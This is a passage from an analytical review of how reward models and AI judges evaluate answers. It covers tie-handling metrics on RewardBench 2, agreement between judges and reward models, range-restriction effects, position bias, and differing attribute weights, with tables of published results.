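$$\text{Specificity} = P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \varepsilon \;\big|\; u(a) = u(b)\big)$$

Discriminative ability is how often the model scores the better of two answers higher by more than the tolerance. Specificity is how often it scores two equally good answers within the tolerance of each other. A model that gave every answer the same score would have perfect specificity and no discriminative ability.

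With a tolerance of zero, ordinary accuracy is the average of accuracy on unequal pairs and accuracy on equal pairs, weighted by each group's share of the pairs. A model that always scores the better answer higher but never produces an exact tie would get 80% if a fifth of the pairs were equal, and 100% if the benchmark left those pairs out, as most do. RewardBench 2 has a subset called Ties, but it contributes only a sixteenth of the total score.

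One of the paper's examples is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Simona Halep, Novak Djokovic, Hsieh Su-wei, Barbora Strýcová, Juan Sebastián Cabal and Robert Farah all won singles or doubles titles that year, so each is a correct answer. Jack Sock and Martina Hingis are wrong answers. Skywork V1, a popular reward model, gave Djokovic −1.3, Strýcová −1.7, Hsieh −8.2, Cabal −15.4 and Farah −19.3. It gave Sock −18.8 and Hingis −21.9.

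The eight names make 12 pairs of a right and a wrong answer and 16 pairs of equally good (or equally bad) answers. With a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork V1 has a discriminative ability of 83.3% and a specificity of 25%. ArmoRM, another reward model, scores on a much smaller scale, so its tolerance is 0.008. Its discriminative ability is 58.3% and its specificity is 18.7%.

The correct answers may not be equally good. Someone who asks for a Wimbledon winner may expect a singles champion, and Viswanathan and colleagues perhaps dismiss such preferences too quickly when they attribute them to personal context, subjective interpretation or bias. But Skywork V1's 18-point gap between Djokovic and Farah, both correct answers, is hard to defend. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap implies odds of about 66 million to one, whereas a 60% preference for Djokovic would imply a gap of only 0.4. Skywork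 V1 also scored Farah below Sock, which is a wrong answer.

### How a perfect ranking can have no ties

A reward model can easily have high discriminative ability and low specificity. Suppose its score is the number of the answer's true quality class times *s*, the distance between adjacent classes, plus an error that depends on things like length or tone. If the error is always smaller than *s*/2 in either direction, every answer in a better class scores above every answer in a worse one, so discriminative ability is perfect. But within each class, the errors spread the scores across a band of width *s*, and two equally good answers almost never get the same score.

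Viswanathan and colleagues work out what a tolerance does in this case. If the errors are spread evenly across the band and ε is in units of *s*, then for neighbouring classes:

$$\text{Discriminative ability} = 1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2} \qquad \text{Specificity} = \varepsilon(2 - \varepsilon)$$

| Tolerance ε | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
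| 0.2 | 98% | 36% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 75% | 81% |
| 0.67 | 78% | 89% | 83% |

Raising the tolerance to 0.2 gains the model 36 points of specificity and loses only 2 of discriminative ability. Beyond that, each further point of specificity comes with a larger loss of discriminative ability. The average of the two measures peaks at 83%, so no tolerance makes the raw scores good at both, even though the ranking contains no mistakes. This is because a single tolerance treats all gaps of the same size alike. A gap of half a unit could separate two equally good answers at opposite ends of one band, or a better and a worse answer on either side of a boundary. Dividing the scores into groups at the right boundaries would fix this, and the paper proposes a method for estimating those boundaries.

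This idealised model assumes that the classes never overlap, that errors have the same spread in each class, and that quality comes in whole steps. The last assumption is the most doubtful for essays or advice, where quality may vary continuously and exact ties may be rare. Specificity would then still usefully measure how often a reward model exaggerates differences too small to matter, but someone would have to set the threshold for "too small".

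### Results on the Ties subset

The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 contains prompts with one or more correct answers and at least three wrong ones. Because reward models use very different scales, Viswanathan and colleagues rescaled the scores for each prompt and set the tolerance at 10% of the spread between its answers' scores. The last two columns of the table show the benchmark's own measures. "All correct on top" is the share of prompts where every correct answer outscored every wrong one. "Clear margin" is the share where the lowest-scoring correct answer beat the highest-scoring wrong one by more than the correct answers' scores differed from each other.

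| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | All correct on top | Clear margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% | 99.0% | 52.0% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% | 88.2% | 46.1% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% | 83.3% | 44.1% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% | 68.6% | 20.6% |

All four models are very good at scoring right answers above wrong ones, but they usually give noticeably different scores to answers that the benchmark treats as equal. These results are close to the idealised model's predictions. When the bands of two classes just touch, each band covers half of the total spread, so a tolerance of 10% of the spread is 0.2 of a band. The formulas then give a discriminative ability of 98% and a specificity of 36%. The reward models therefore behave roughly as if the errors within a class were as large as they could be without changing the order of the classes.

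The specificity figures depend heavily on the tolerance. A tolerance of zero would bring specificity close to zero for any model with continuous scores, and a tolerance of 100% would make it perfect, so a specificity of 42% means little without the tolerance. Viswanathan and colleagues chose 10% because it gave the unmodified reward models their best average score in most settings. The right tolerance depends on the use. Best-of-*n* sampling has no tolerance, because it picks the highest-scoring answer however small its lead.

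Specificity on this subset also depends partly on how a reward model scores answers below the top. Every prompt has at least three wrong answers, and the calculation treats them all as equally bad. A reward model that gives a near miss and a nonsensical answer different scores is arguably right to do so, but its specificity goes down.

The clear-margin figure avoids that problem because it ignores differences among the wrong answers. Skywork V1 scored every correct answer above every wrong one for 99% of prompts, but had a clear margin for only 52%. On nearly half of the prompts, the gap between the highest and lowest scores for correct answers was at least as large as the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell which gap separated correct answers from wrong ones.

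## Do reward models and AI judges agree with one another about the best answers?

AI judges agree almost perfectly about which language models write better answers on average, but much less about individual answers. Two reward models that are equally accurate on a benchmark also often pick different best answers from the same set of candidates. When evaluators do agree, it may be because they share a bias.

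### Agreement about models and about answers

In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent, tested AI judges on answers from 32 language models to 100 writing tasks. The tasks ranged from fiction to technical reports, half in English and half in Chinese. Eight of the models were base models, which have had no training in following instructions, 13 were instruction-tuned models, and 11 were reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

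Three AI judges (Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) scored every answer from 1 to 10 on five criteria chosen for the task. Each judge did this at 11 settings of temperature, which controls how random a language model's output is, for a total of 105,600 evaluations.

| What the judges agree about | Measure | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The order of the 32 models by average score | Spearman correlation | 0.99 |
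| One model's scores across the 100 tasks | Pearson correlation | 0.72 |
| The same scores, with differences in leniency counted as disagreement | Intraclass correlation | 0.67 |

The judges also ranked the three kinds of model in the expected order, with average scores of 3.05 for base models, 5.38 for instruction-tuned models and 5.96 for reasoning models, so they can make coarse distinctions.

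Averaging could produce the correlation of 0.99 even if the judges often disagreed about individual answers. Suppose each judge's score for an answer includes an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is large on a ten-point scale. Averaging over 100 answers reduces that to 0.15 points. The 32 models' average scores have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so the judges' averages would still correlate at about 0.99. A developer who finds that two judges produce the same leaderboard therefore learns little about whether they would choose the same answer. Song and colleagues object that developers routinely validate judges on whole models and then use them to score single answers in training.

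The 0.72 isn't quite the right figure for best-of-*n* sampling either, because it reflects agreement about which tasks a model handled well, rather than which of several answers to one task is best. Judges who all notice that some tasks are harder will agree more across tasks without being any better at choosing between two answers to the same task. For several samples from one model, agreement is probably lower than 0.72.

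The drop from 0.72 to 0.67 matters less for selection. If one judge scores every answer half a point higher than another, the intraclass correlation falls, but both judges still rank the same answer first.

### Do judges agree less about better writing?

Song and colleagues argue that agreement is weakest among the best answers. At a temperature of zero, the average correlation between judges was 0.81 for answers from base models, 0.77 for instruction-tuned models and 0.76 for reasoning models. Across all 32 models, judges tended to agree less about the answers of models with higher average scores (rank correlation −0.51, p = 0.003).

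The pattern is less tidy for individual models. The table shows the five with the highest scores and a selection of the weaker ones.

| Model | Rank by score | Average score | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 7.77 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 2 | 6.83 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 3 | 6.72 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning | 4 | 6.69 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 5 | 6.62 | 0.78 |
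| Qwen3-30B, base | 25 | 3.91 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 28 | 3.33 | 0.67 |
| Llama-4-Scout, base | 31 | 2.04 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 32 | 1.22 | 0.60 |

The judges agree unusually little about the two best models, but their agreement on the next three is at or just above the average of 0.78 for all 32 models. They agree least about the worst model. Song and colleagues explain that its output is so incoherent that the judges disagree about how to penalise it.

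Averaging by type of model also understates how much less the judges agree about good writing than bad, because three of the reasoning models are weak writers, scoring between 3.6 and 4.9, and the judges agree about them unusually often. When the models are sorted by score, average agreement is 0.74 for the better half and 0.81 for the worse half. Within the better half, the correlation between quality and agreement is only −0.34, which is indistinguishable from zero with 16 models. The data support a modest difference in agreement between strong and weak models better than a steady decline in agreement as quality rises.

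A strong model's answers may vary less in quality, which lowers correlations, so even that difference doesn't necessarily mean the judges are worse at assessing good writing.

### Asking judges to state what they know

Song and colleagues suspect that the judges agree partly because they all reward the same surface features, such as neat formatting, fluent prose and a confident tone. To test this, they changed the procedure for two of the models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. Before scoring, each judge had to write down relevant expert knowledge, list biases that might affect its scores, and draw up its own rubric for the task. They reasoned that agreement would fall if it was based on surface features but not if it was based on real understanding. Agreement fell from 0.64 to 0.43 for DeepSeek-R1, and from 0.67 to 0.53 for Qwen3-235B.

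One task was to write a patent disclosure based on an academic paper. Under the original procedure, the answer averaged 8.0 for structure and 7.7 for content. Under the new procedure, Gemini gave it 10, Claude 6.4 and GPT 3.2. Claude and GPT both detected that the answer misused zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving a claim without revealing anything else. Gemini's comments praised the technical detail, much of which was made up.

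In another case, Claude gave 3.0 to a piece of creative writing because it was an outline rather than the story the user had asked for, while Gemini gave it 9.7. But the judges sometimes agree on good work. All three gave an advertisement for redwood furniture between 8.28 and 8.40.

The effect varied by subject. Agreement rose by 0.27 on academic tasks and 0.22 on educational ones, but fell by 0.06 on literary ones. Song and colleagues suggest that stating expert knowledge gives judges a common standard where a profession has one, such as rules for citing sources. In literature, it exposes real differences in taste, because there is no correct answer to whether a Gothic story should put dread before psychological ambiguity.

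This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Each subject had only 12 to 19 tasks, so a correlation of about 0.6 has a standard error of 0.15 to 0.19, far larger than the change for literature. The subject results are also hard to reconcile with the overall result, because agreement fell by 0.18 on average at the same temperature, yet the largest changes reported for individual subjects are increases. Song and colleagues don't explain this discrepancy.

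The overall fall could also have a simpler explanation. All three judges used the same criteria in the original procedure, but each wrote its own in the new one. Song and colleagues ran further tests that help separate the effects of knowledge from those of the rubric.

| Rubric | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Each judge writes its own | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Five shared headings, with each judge's own criteria | 0.54 | 0.70 |
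| Claude writes one rubric for everyone | 0.61 | 0.65 |

When the judges shared a single rubric based on expert knowledge, agreement was close to its original level of 0.64 and 0.67, although the bottom row covers only Gemini and GPT. Most of the fall may therefore have come from differences between rubrics rather than from more reasoning about the subject.

Song and colleagues calculate that shared rubric headings alone (content, style, structure, language and creativity) account for 62% of the agreement, and they treat this share as an artefact. That seems too harsh, since a rubric is supposed to make graders agree by telling them what to look for. But two judges with the same rubric are not independent checks on each other, because if the rubric leaves out something important, both are likely to overlook it.

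The study has no human labels, so it can't establish which procedure gives more accurate scores, but Song and colleagues trained one reward model on each kind of judgement. With the original judgements, quality peaked at step 400 and then declined, while with the new ones it held up until step 1,200. They describe the experiment as preliminary because it used a single eight-billion-parameter model on a subset of the tasks.

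### Agreement on a checklist

Judges also disagree when they only have to answer yes or no. In *COMPLEXIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models on 1,471 tasks, each with a checklist of requirements such as staying in character as a tour guide. A program can check about a fifth of the 10,003 checklist items, and the rest need a judge. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B each judged the same answers.

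The three judges ranked the 14 models almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98, and all of them put Claude Opus 4.6 first. On the individual items that needed a judge, each pair of judges gave the same verdict 92.7% to 94.5% of the time. But each judge passed about 90% of these items, so two judges would agree on about 85% by chance, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.53 to 0.64.

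These disagreements are frequent enough to affect which answer wins. The average task has between five and six items that need a judge. If disagreements were random, two judges would differ on at least one item in 26% to 34% of tasks. Disagreements probably cluster on the harder tasks, which would lower that figure, but a single item can decide which of two good answers gets full marks.

Judges did not disagree more about the answers of stronger models in this test. The kappas for the two Gemini models, which were among the best four, ranged from 0.51 to 0.65, much like those for the other models. This is some evidence against a general rule that judges agree less about better answers. Perhaps checking for a persona is no harder in an excellent answer than in a mediocre one, while overall writing quality gets harder to compare as it improves.

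The judges' main disagreement near the top of the ranking may reflect bias. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 second, while the other two judges ranked it fourth, behind two Gemini models. Claude Opus 4.6 was more lenient towards every model than the average of the other judges, by about 5 percentage points for most models and about 8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and itself. The extra leniency towards the Claude models could be favouritism, or the other judges could be too strict with them. Xu and colleagues looked for self-preference in GPT-OSS 120B, which was also both a judge and a contestant, and found no clear sign of it.

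### Reward models that differ only by chance

Reward models can disagree even when the same developer trains them on the same human preferences. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed this by changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. They pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, varying only the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same human preferences, giving 25 reward models per size for each task.

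These models scored about the same on accuracy, the usual measure. On a test of Reddit summaries, the 25 smallest averaged 65.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points.

Eisenstein and colleagues then used each model for best-of-*n* sampling and had the others score its picks. They had adjusted the training loss to keep the scores comparable across models. The table gives the results for the smallest models on Reddit summaries. "Same winner" is how often two models with different pretraining seeds picked the same summary.

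| *n* | Score from the model that picked | Score from models with the same pretraining | Score from models with different pretraining | Same winner | Same winner by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.981 | 0.963 | 0.915 | 81% | 50% |
| 4 | 1.275 | 1.243 | 1.155 | 67% | 25% |
| 16 | 1.696 | 1.640 | 1.486 | 45% | 6% |
| 64 | 1.991 | 1.914 | 1.708 | 30% | 2% |

A reward model scores its own pick higher than other reward models do, because it tends to pick answers whose scores its own errors inflate. When the other models have different pretraining, this gap grows from 0.07 at *n* = 2 to 0.28 at *n* = 64. But the total improvement over a single random summary, which scores 0.60 on average, also grows. The other models' scores therefore show 83% of the improvement at *n* = 2 and 80% at *n* = 64.

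Reward models agree much less about which answer is best. With 64 candidates, two models with different pretraining choose different summaries 70% of the time. Each still gives the other's choice a high score, so they mostly seem to agree on which summaries are good but disagree about which is best. If so, counting how often evaluators choose the same winner overstates how much their disagreement matters.

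However, the 80% probably overstates the real improvement, because all of these models learned from the same preferences and can share the same errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors when they used the reward models in reinforcement learning. For a chat assistant, training against three of five reward models raised the share of answers written as lists to roughly 50%, though lists had made up only about 8% of both the answers people preferred and those they rejected. Averaging the scores of all five models had the same effect.

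Much of the disagreement comes from pretraining. Two reward models that differed only in fine-tuning picked the same summary from 64 candidates 59% of the time, almost twice as often as models from different pretraining runs. Larger models were no more consistent. At three billion parameters, the largest size tested, models with different pretraining agreed only 26% of the time. These models are small by current standards and were only 71% accurate on this task, so today's reward models may well agree more often.

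### Looking for the sharpest disagreements

Random samples of answers contain many pairs that every reward model ranks the same way. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, searched instead for the pairs on which reward models differ most. They took 1,000 prompts and generated five answers to each, using a pool of 20 language models. They then rescaled each reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For two reward models *A* and *B*, with rescaled scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the discrepancy on a pair of answers $a_1$ and $a_2$ is:

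$$\Big|\,\big[s_A(a_1) - s_A(a_2)\big] - \big[s_B(a_1) - s_B(a_2)\big]\,\Big|$$

The discrepancy between two reward models is largest when one strongly prefers the first answer and the other strongly prefers the second. Ten reward models form 45 pairings, and taking the ten largest discrepancies from each pairing gave 450 pairs of answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged which answer in each pair was better.

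The reward models' agreement with Claude ranged from 24.9% to 91.6%. The average is 50% because when two reward models prefer opposite answers, Claude's verdict matches exactly one of them. A score of 24.9% means that when the reward model strongly disagreed with another, Claude usually agreed with the other one. It doesn't mean that the reward model is usually wrong.

The order of the models is very different from their order on RewardBench 2, and it doesn't match the other tests either:

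- Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first, although its correlation with people on Infinity-Chat was close to zero for the most closely matched answers.
- QRM-Gemma-2-27B came second with 74.8%, and it had hardly any correlation with people on Infinity-Chat even with the easy pairs included.
- Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the best model on RMGAP's test of style, came seventh with 37.6%.

A developer who wanted the best available reward model would get a different answer from each test.

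Luo and colleagues' ranking has its own weaknesses. The verdicts come from Claude, another AI judge, rather than from people, so a reward model that shares Claude's biases would do well. The rescaling also depends on each model's highest and lowest scores, so one outlier can shrink the differences between all of that model's other scores and change which pairs the search selects.

These pairs show that reward models with good benchmark results can disagree strongly about the same two answers. The pairs don't mainly test fine distinctions, because at least one reward model must score the two answers far apart in quality.

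### Ranking the greatest thing ever

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, nine of them from its top twenty. They used each model to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", so they did not have to choose a sample of answers. A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, usually a word or part of one, and these models have vocabularies of about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

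Two reward models from the same developer gave different rankings. One put "LOVE" first, with words such as "wonder" and "hope" near the top. The other put "freedom" first, with "opportunity" and "discovery" near the top. The bottom of the first model's ranking was mostly slurs and words for violence, while the bottom of the second's was mostly fragments of computer code.

Christian and colleagues also compared the reward models with people, using a website where volunteers choose between things, people and ideas taken from Wikipedia. The site had 1.8 million comparisons from about 12,500 users, covering more than 7,000 items. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The last column below converts tau to the share of pairs put in the same order, ignoring ties.

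| Rankings compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Two reward models, all items | 0.55 | 78% |
| Reward models and people, all items | 0.29 | 65% |
| Reward models and people, people's top 100 | 0.19 | 60% |
| Reward models and people, people's bottom 100 | 0.08 | 54% |

In the last two rows, the reward models matched people poorly on both groups of 100 but did better on the items people liked most, which goes against the idea that agreement is worst at the top. Christian and colleagues connect this to how the models' scores are distributed, with most answers bunched at the low end and a few scoring well above the rest.

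I would not put much weight on the difference between 0.19 and 0.08, since each figure has a standard error of up to about 0.07. The task also differs from judging chatbot answers, because people may have no settled view about which of two terrible things is worse, but they can usually tell a slightly flawed answer from a useless one.

The reward models did not agree on a top answer here either. Five of the ten ranked "Unconditional love" first, while others ranked "Compassion", "Imagination", "Sports bra" or the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first. People's first choice was "Universe", which the reward models ranked about 320th on average.

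The reward models agreed with one another (0.55) much more than with people (0.29). Part of this gap arises because the volunteers saw pictures and answered a slightly different question, "Which do you rank higher?". *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that AI judges also agree with one another more than with people.

Reward models likely agree in part because many of them start from the same few pretrained language models. Christian and colleagues found that reward models with the same starting model ranked tokens more similarly, even after accounting for their positions on RewardBench.

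Some of the judgments the reward models share are clearly wrong. People ranked the entry "Black people" about 200th, while the reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average. Christian and colleagues suspect that training for harmlessness caused this, because names of minority groups appear unusually often in the answers that annotators reject as unsafe. A developer who checked one of these reward models against another could easily have taken their agreement as confirmation that the low ranking was correct.

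## Is the disagreement at the top more than statistical noise?

Statistical noise can explain much of the disagreement at the top. Any evaluator whose scores contain some error will look less accurate on a narrow band of good answers than on the full range, even if its errors are no larger there. But evaluators also disagree in consistent ways that researchers can trace to particular causes. Collecting more scores from the same evaluators would not remove this disagreement.

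### Why correlations fall in a narrow range

Statisticians call the first effect range restriction. Put quality and score on scales with a standard deviation of 1, and call the correlation between them *r*. The score is then *r* times the quality, plus an error with a variance of 1 − *r*². Now keep only a band of answers in which the standard deviation of quality is *u*, a fraction of the original spread. The error stays the same size, so the variance of the scores falls to *r*²*u*² + 1 − *r*², and their covariance with quality falls to *ru*². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation within the band:

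$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

The table applies this to an evaluator with a correlation of 0.8, assuming quality follows a bell curve. The last column shows the correlation between two such evaluators with independent errors.

| Answers compared | Spread of quality (*u*) | Correlation with quality | Correlation between two evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
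| Top half | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Top tenth | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Top hundredth | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Middle tenth | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The evaluator has no bias towards any kind of answer, and its errors are the same size in every row. Its correlation with quality still falls by 40% in the top tenth and by more than half in the top hundredth.

The formula can also be used to test whether the top is special. The bottom tenth of a bell curve is as spread out as the top tenth, so agreement should be equally low there. Agreement should be far lower in the middle tenth, where answers are packed most tightly. If evaluators agree less about the best answers than about an equally wide band elsewhere, range restriction doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

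In the formula, however, an error of a given size lowers the correlation by the same amount whether it is a one-off mistake or a consistent bias toward long answers, as long as it is unrelated to quality. A low correlation at the top therefore can't show whether the disagreement is random.

### Do errors on close pairs matter?

Brocai and Becker argue that errors on close pairs also do little harm. Random reversals on close pairs average out over many comparisons, while errors on distant pairs tend to push a text's score in one direction.

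The test used six small AI judges and two collections of educational texts. One had 200 reading passages that teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and the other had 200 student essays that people had graded from 1 to 6. Each judge compared each pair of texts twice, with the order reversed the second time. A judge counted as consistent on a pair if it picked the same text both times.

A judge's consistency on the quarter of pairs that people rated furthest apart strongly predicted how well its ranking matched the human one, with a correlation of 0.90. For consistency on the closest quarter, the correlation was only 0.25. In the extreme case, Gemma-3-4B was consistent on 9% of the closest pairs of reading passages and 46% of the furthest, yet its ranking correlated with the teachers' at 0.68. GPT-5.4-nano was consistent on 72% of the closest pairs and 90% of the furthest, but its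 ranking correlated with the teachers' at almost the same level, 0.69.

These correlations use 12 data points, one for each judge on each collection. Recalculated from the published figures for each collection separately, the correlation for the closest pairs is 0.03 on the reading passages and 0.83 on the essays. Neither figure is reliable with only six judges, but the finding that consistency on close pairs predicts little comes almost entirely from the reading passages.

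The experiment also measured how well judges order 200 texts of widely varying quality, not how well they choose among several good answers to one prompt.

### An earlier argument about summaries

Researchers had a similar argument about automatic metrics before AI judges became common. *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range* (Peyrard, 2019) examined five metrics that score a summary by comparing it with human-written ones. Developers had validated these metrics on summaries from 2008 and 2009 systems, but newer systems wrote better summaries.

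To get enough good summaries, Peyrard used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines candidates and keeps those that score well. It produced 160,523 summaries, ranging from random ones to the best possible under each metric. Over the full range, every pair of metrics had a Kendall's tau of at least 0.64. Among summaries that beat a standard baseline, the highest tau was 0.28, and six of the ten pairs had a negative tau.

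Peyrard anticipated the objection about range restriction. His high-scoring summaries covered 38% of the full range of scores. The older human-judged summaries covered only 35%, and there were fewer per topic, but the metrics agreed fairly well on them.

Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, repeated the analysis with six metrics. They divided each document's score range into three equal-width bands and measured agreement within each band. The table shows their published tau values, averaged over all 15 pairs of metrics. TAC is the data Peyrard used, and CNN/DailyMail is a larger collection of news articles.

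| Dataset | Full range | Bottom third | Middle third | Top third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAC | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

Agreement is much lower within every band than over the full range, but the top band doesn't consistently have the lowest agreement, and on TAC it has the highest of the three. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the width of the band matters more than its position, and the averages support this.

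Peyrard's selection of summaries probably also made agreement look worse. He kept a summary if it beat the baseline on at least one metric. If two metrics are unrelated and a researcher keeps every summary that is above the median on either, a third of the kept summaries will be above the median on both metrics and two-thirds on only one. Among the kept summaries, a high score on one metric makes a high score on the other less likely, which may explain some of the negative correlations.

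However, the results do not mean that the disagreement was random. All of these metrics are fixed calculations, so they give the same summary the same score every time. ROUGE-1 counts the words that a summary shares with the human one, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words they share. These two metrics kept agreeing even in narrow bands, with a tau on TAC of 0.92 over the full range and between 0.82 and 0.85 in each third. In the top third, ROUGE-1 and BERTScore, which compares meanings using a language model, had a tau of only 0.29. The summaries were close enough for differences between the metrics to determine their order, but metrics that measured nearly the same thing could still rank them consistently.

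### The same argument about translations

Each year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) tests how well automatic metrics match human ratings of translation systems. In 2019 the organisers found very high correlations when they included all the systems. In 7 of 18 language pairs, the correlation fell as they removed the weaker systems, and it approached zero or turned negative when only the best four remained.

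Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, checked whether this was limited to the best systems. They calculated the correlation between metric and human scores for every group of four or eight neighbouring systems in the human ranking. The correlations varied widely, with no consistent relation to system quality. For German to English, BLEU, the most widely used metric, correlated perfectly with the human scores for the systems ranked second to fifth but had a correlation of −1 for the top four, although the two groups differ by only one system.

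The high correlations over all systems were misleading too, because a few very bad systems can produce them. Across 22 English-to-German systems, the metric YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with human scores, but this fell to −0.01 without the two outliers. Its scores separated the very bad systems from the rest but were uninformative about differences among the rest.

Mathur and colleagues conclude that 10 to 15 systems per language pair are too few to show whether metrics get worse at the top. A sample that small could hide a real decline or create a false one, so the question remains open. They also found signs of shared bias. When they compared pairs of systems, more than half of each metric's errors were shared by all five metrics. Some of these could be mistakes in the human ratings, which would count against every metric.

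### Does an evaluator repeat its own fine distinctions?

A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so it doesn't reverse close calls when it scores them again, the way it often would if they were like coin tosses. Two reward models that rank two good answers in opposite orders will keep doing so, and averaging repeated scores won't remove the disagreement. The cause can still be arbitrary, as it was for the reward models that differed only in their pretraining seeds.

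AI judges are less stable. In Brocai and Becker's experiment, five of the six judges were consistent on 57% to 78% of the closest pairs, compared with 84% to 97% of the furthest. Random choice would give 50%, so their choices on close pairs were partly repeatable. The sixth judge, Gemma-3-4B, was consistent on only 9% because it almost always picked whichever text came first.

The reversals mostly weren't random either. Random reversals would have favoured the first text half the time and the second text half the time. For five of the six judges, at least 86% of the reversals on each collection favoured one position. GPT-5.4-mini favoured the first text in 97% of its reversals on reading passages and the second text in 97% of its reversals on essays. Brocai and Becker treat a reversal as a sign that the judge finds the pair too close to call. That is reasonable if a developer asks in both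 orders and counts a reversal as a tie, but a developer who asks only once gets a verdict that depends on the order of the answers.

### Different weights on the same attributes

Evaluators can also disagree because they prioritize different qualities. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 21 AI judges and 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. Each judge gave an overall verdict on each pair and, in separate queries, compared the two answers on each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and factual accuracy. The judges made every attribute comparison twice, once with the answers in each order, for a total of 182.7 million queries.

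Cao and colleagues then estimated how much each attribute counted towards a judge's overall verdicts:

$$P(\text{judge } j \text{ prefers } A) = \sigma\big(b_j + \mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{d}_j\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_j$ lists the judge's attribute comparisons (+1 if answer A has more of the attribute, −1 if B does, 0 if the result is unclear), $\mathbf{w}_j$ is the list of weights, $b_j$ is a constant and σ is the logistic function.

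Each judge's weights were stable, with a reliability between 0.91 and 0.99 across separate halves of the data, but the average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.61. If the judges had the same priorities and differed only through random error, two judges' weights should match about as closely as two estimates for one judge. The correlation was 0.58 when Cao and colleagues used the same attribute comparisons for every judge, so the difference doesn't come only from how judges assess the attributes. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

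Cao and colleagues also claim that judges mostly agree about the attributes, even when they choose different winners. In one case, 8 judges preferred the first of two home-workout plans and 11 preferred the second. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 who gave a consistent answer found the first more insightful. Across the dataset, pairs of judges agreed on 91.9% of attribute comparisons when they chose the same winner and 85.9% when they chose different ones.

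The evidence for this second claim is weaker. Those percentages include an attribute only if each judge gave the same answer in both orders, which was true of just 22% of the comparisons where the judges chose different winners. This filter removes the close calls and leaves mostly coarse distinctions. Without it, using a single reading of each attribute, agreement falls to 78.5% and 69.5%. The overall verdicts were not filtered this way because the judges gave them only once.

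When Cao and colleagues count "no clear difference" as a separate verdict, the comparison reverses, with an average kappa of 0.425 for the attributes and 0.491 for the overall verdicts. Agreement is also low on some of the most important attributes. Even with the filter, judges who chose different winners agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64% of the time.

A further test used only pairs of verdicts where two judges had consistently assessed at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners 14.5% of the time. Different priorities could explain this, but so could random error. Two judges who each gave the wrong overall verdict at random 8% of the time would disagree about as often.

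The stable weights are therefore the best evidence here that disagreement between judges is more than noise. But they describe each judge's behaviour across all kinds of pairs, so they do not show that differences in priorities matter more among the best answers.

### Hidden context

Differences in priorities cause a further problem when a developer trains one reward model on many people's choices. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input. It could be who the annotator is, which instructions they had, or even the day of the week.

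They imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. The developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US programme for students from low-income families. Most users are well off and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. This helps the majority slightly but does much more harm to the students who need the grant. Those students would vote the same way every time, so their disagreement isn't noise, though a statistician who saw only the votes might mistake it for noise.

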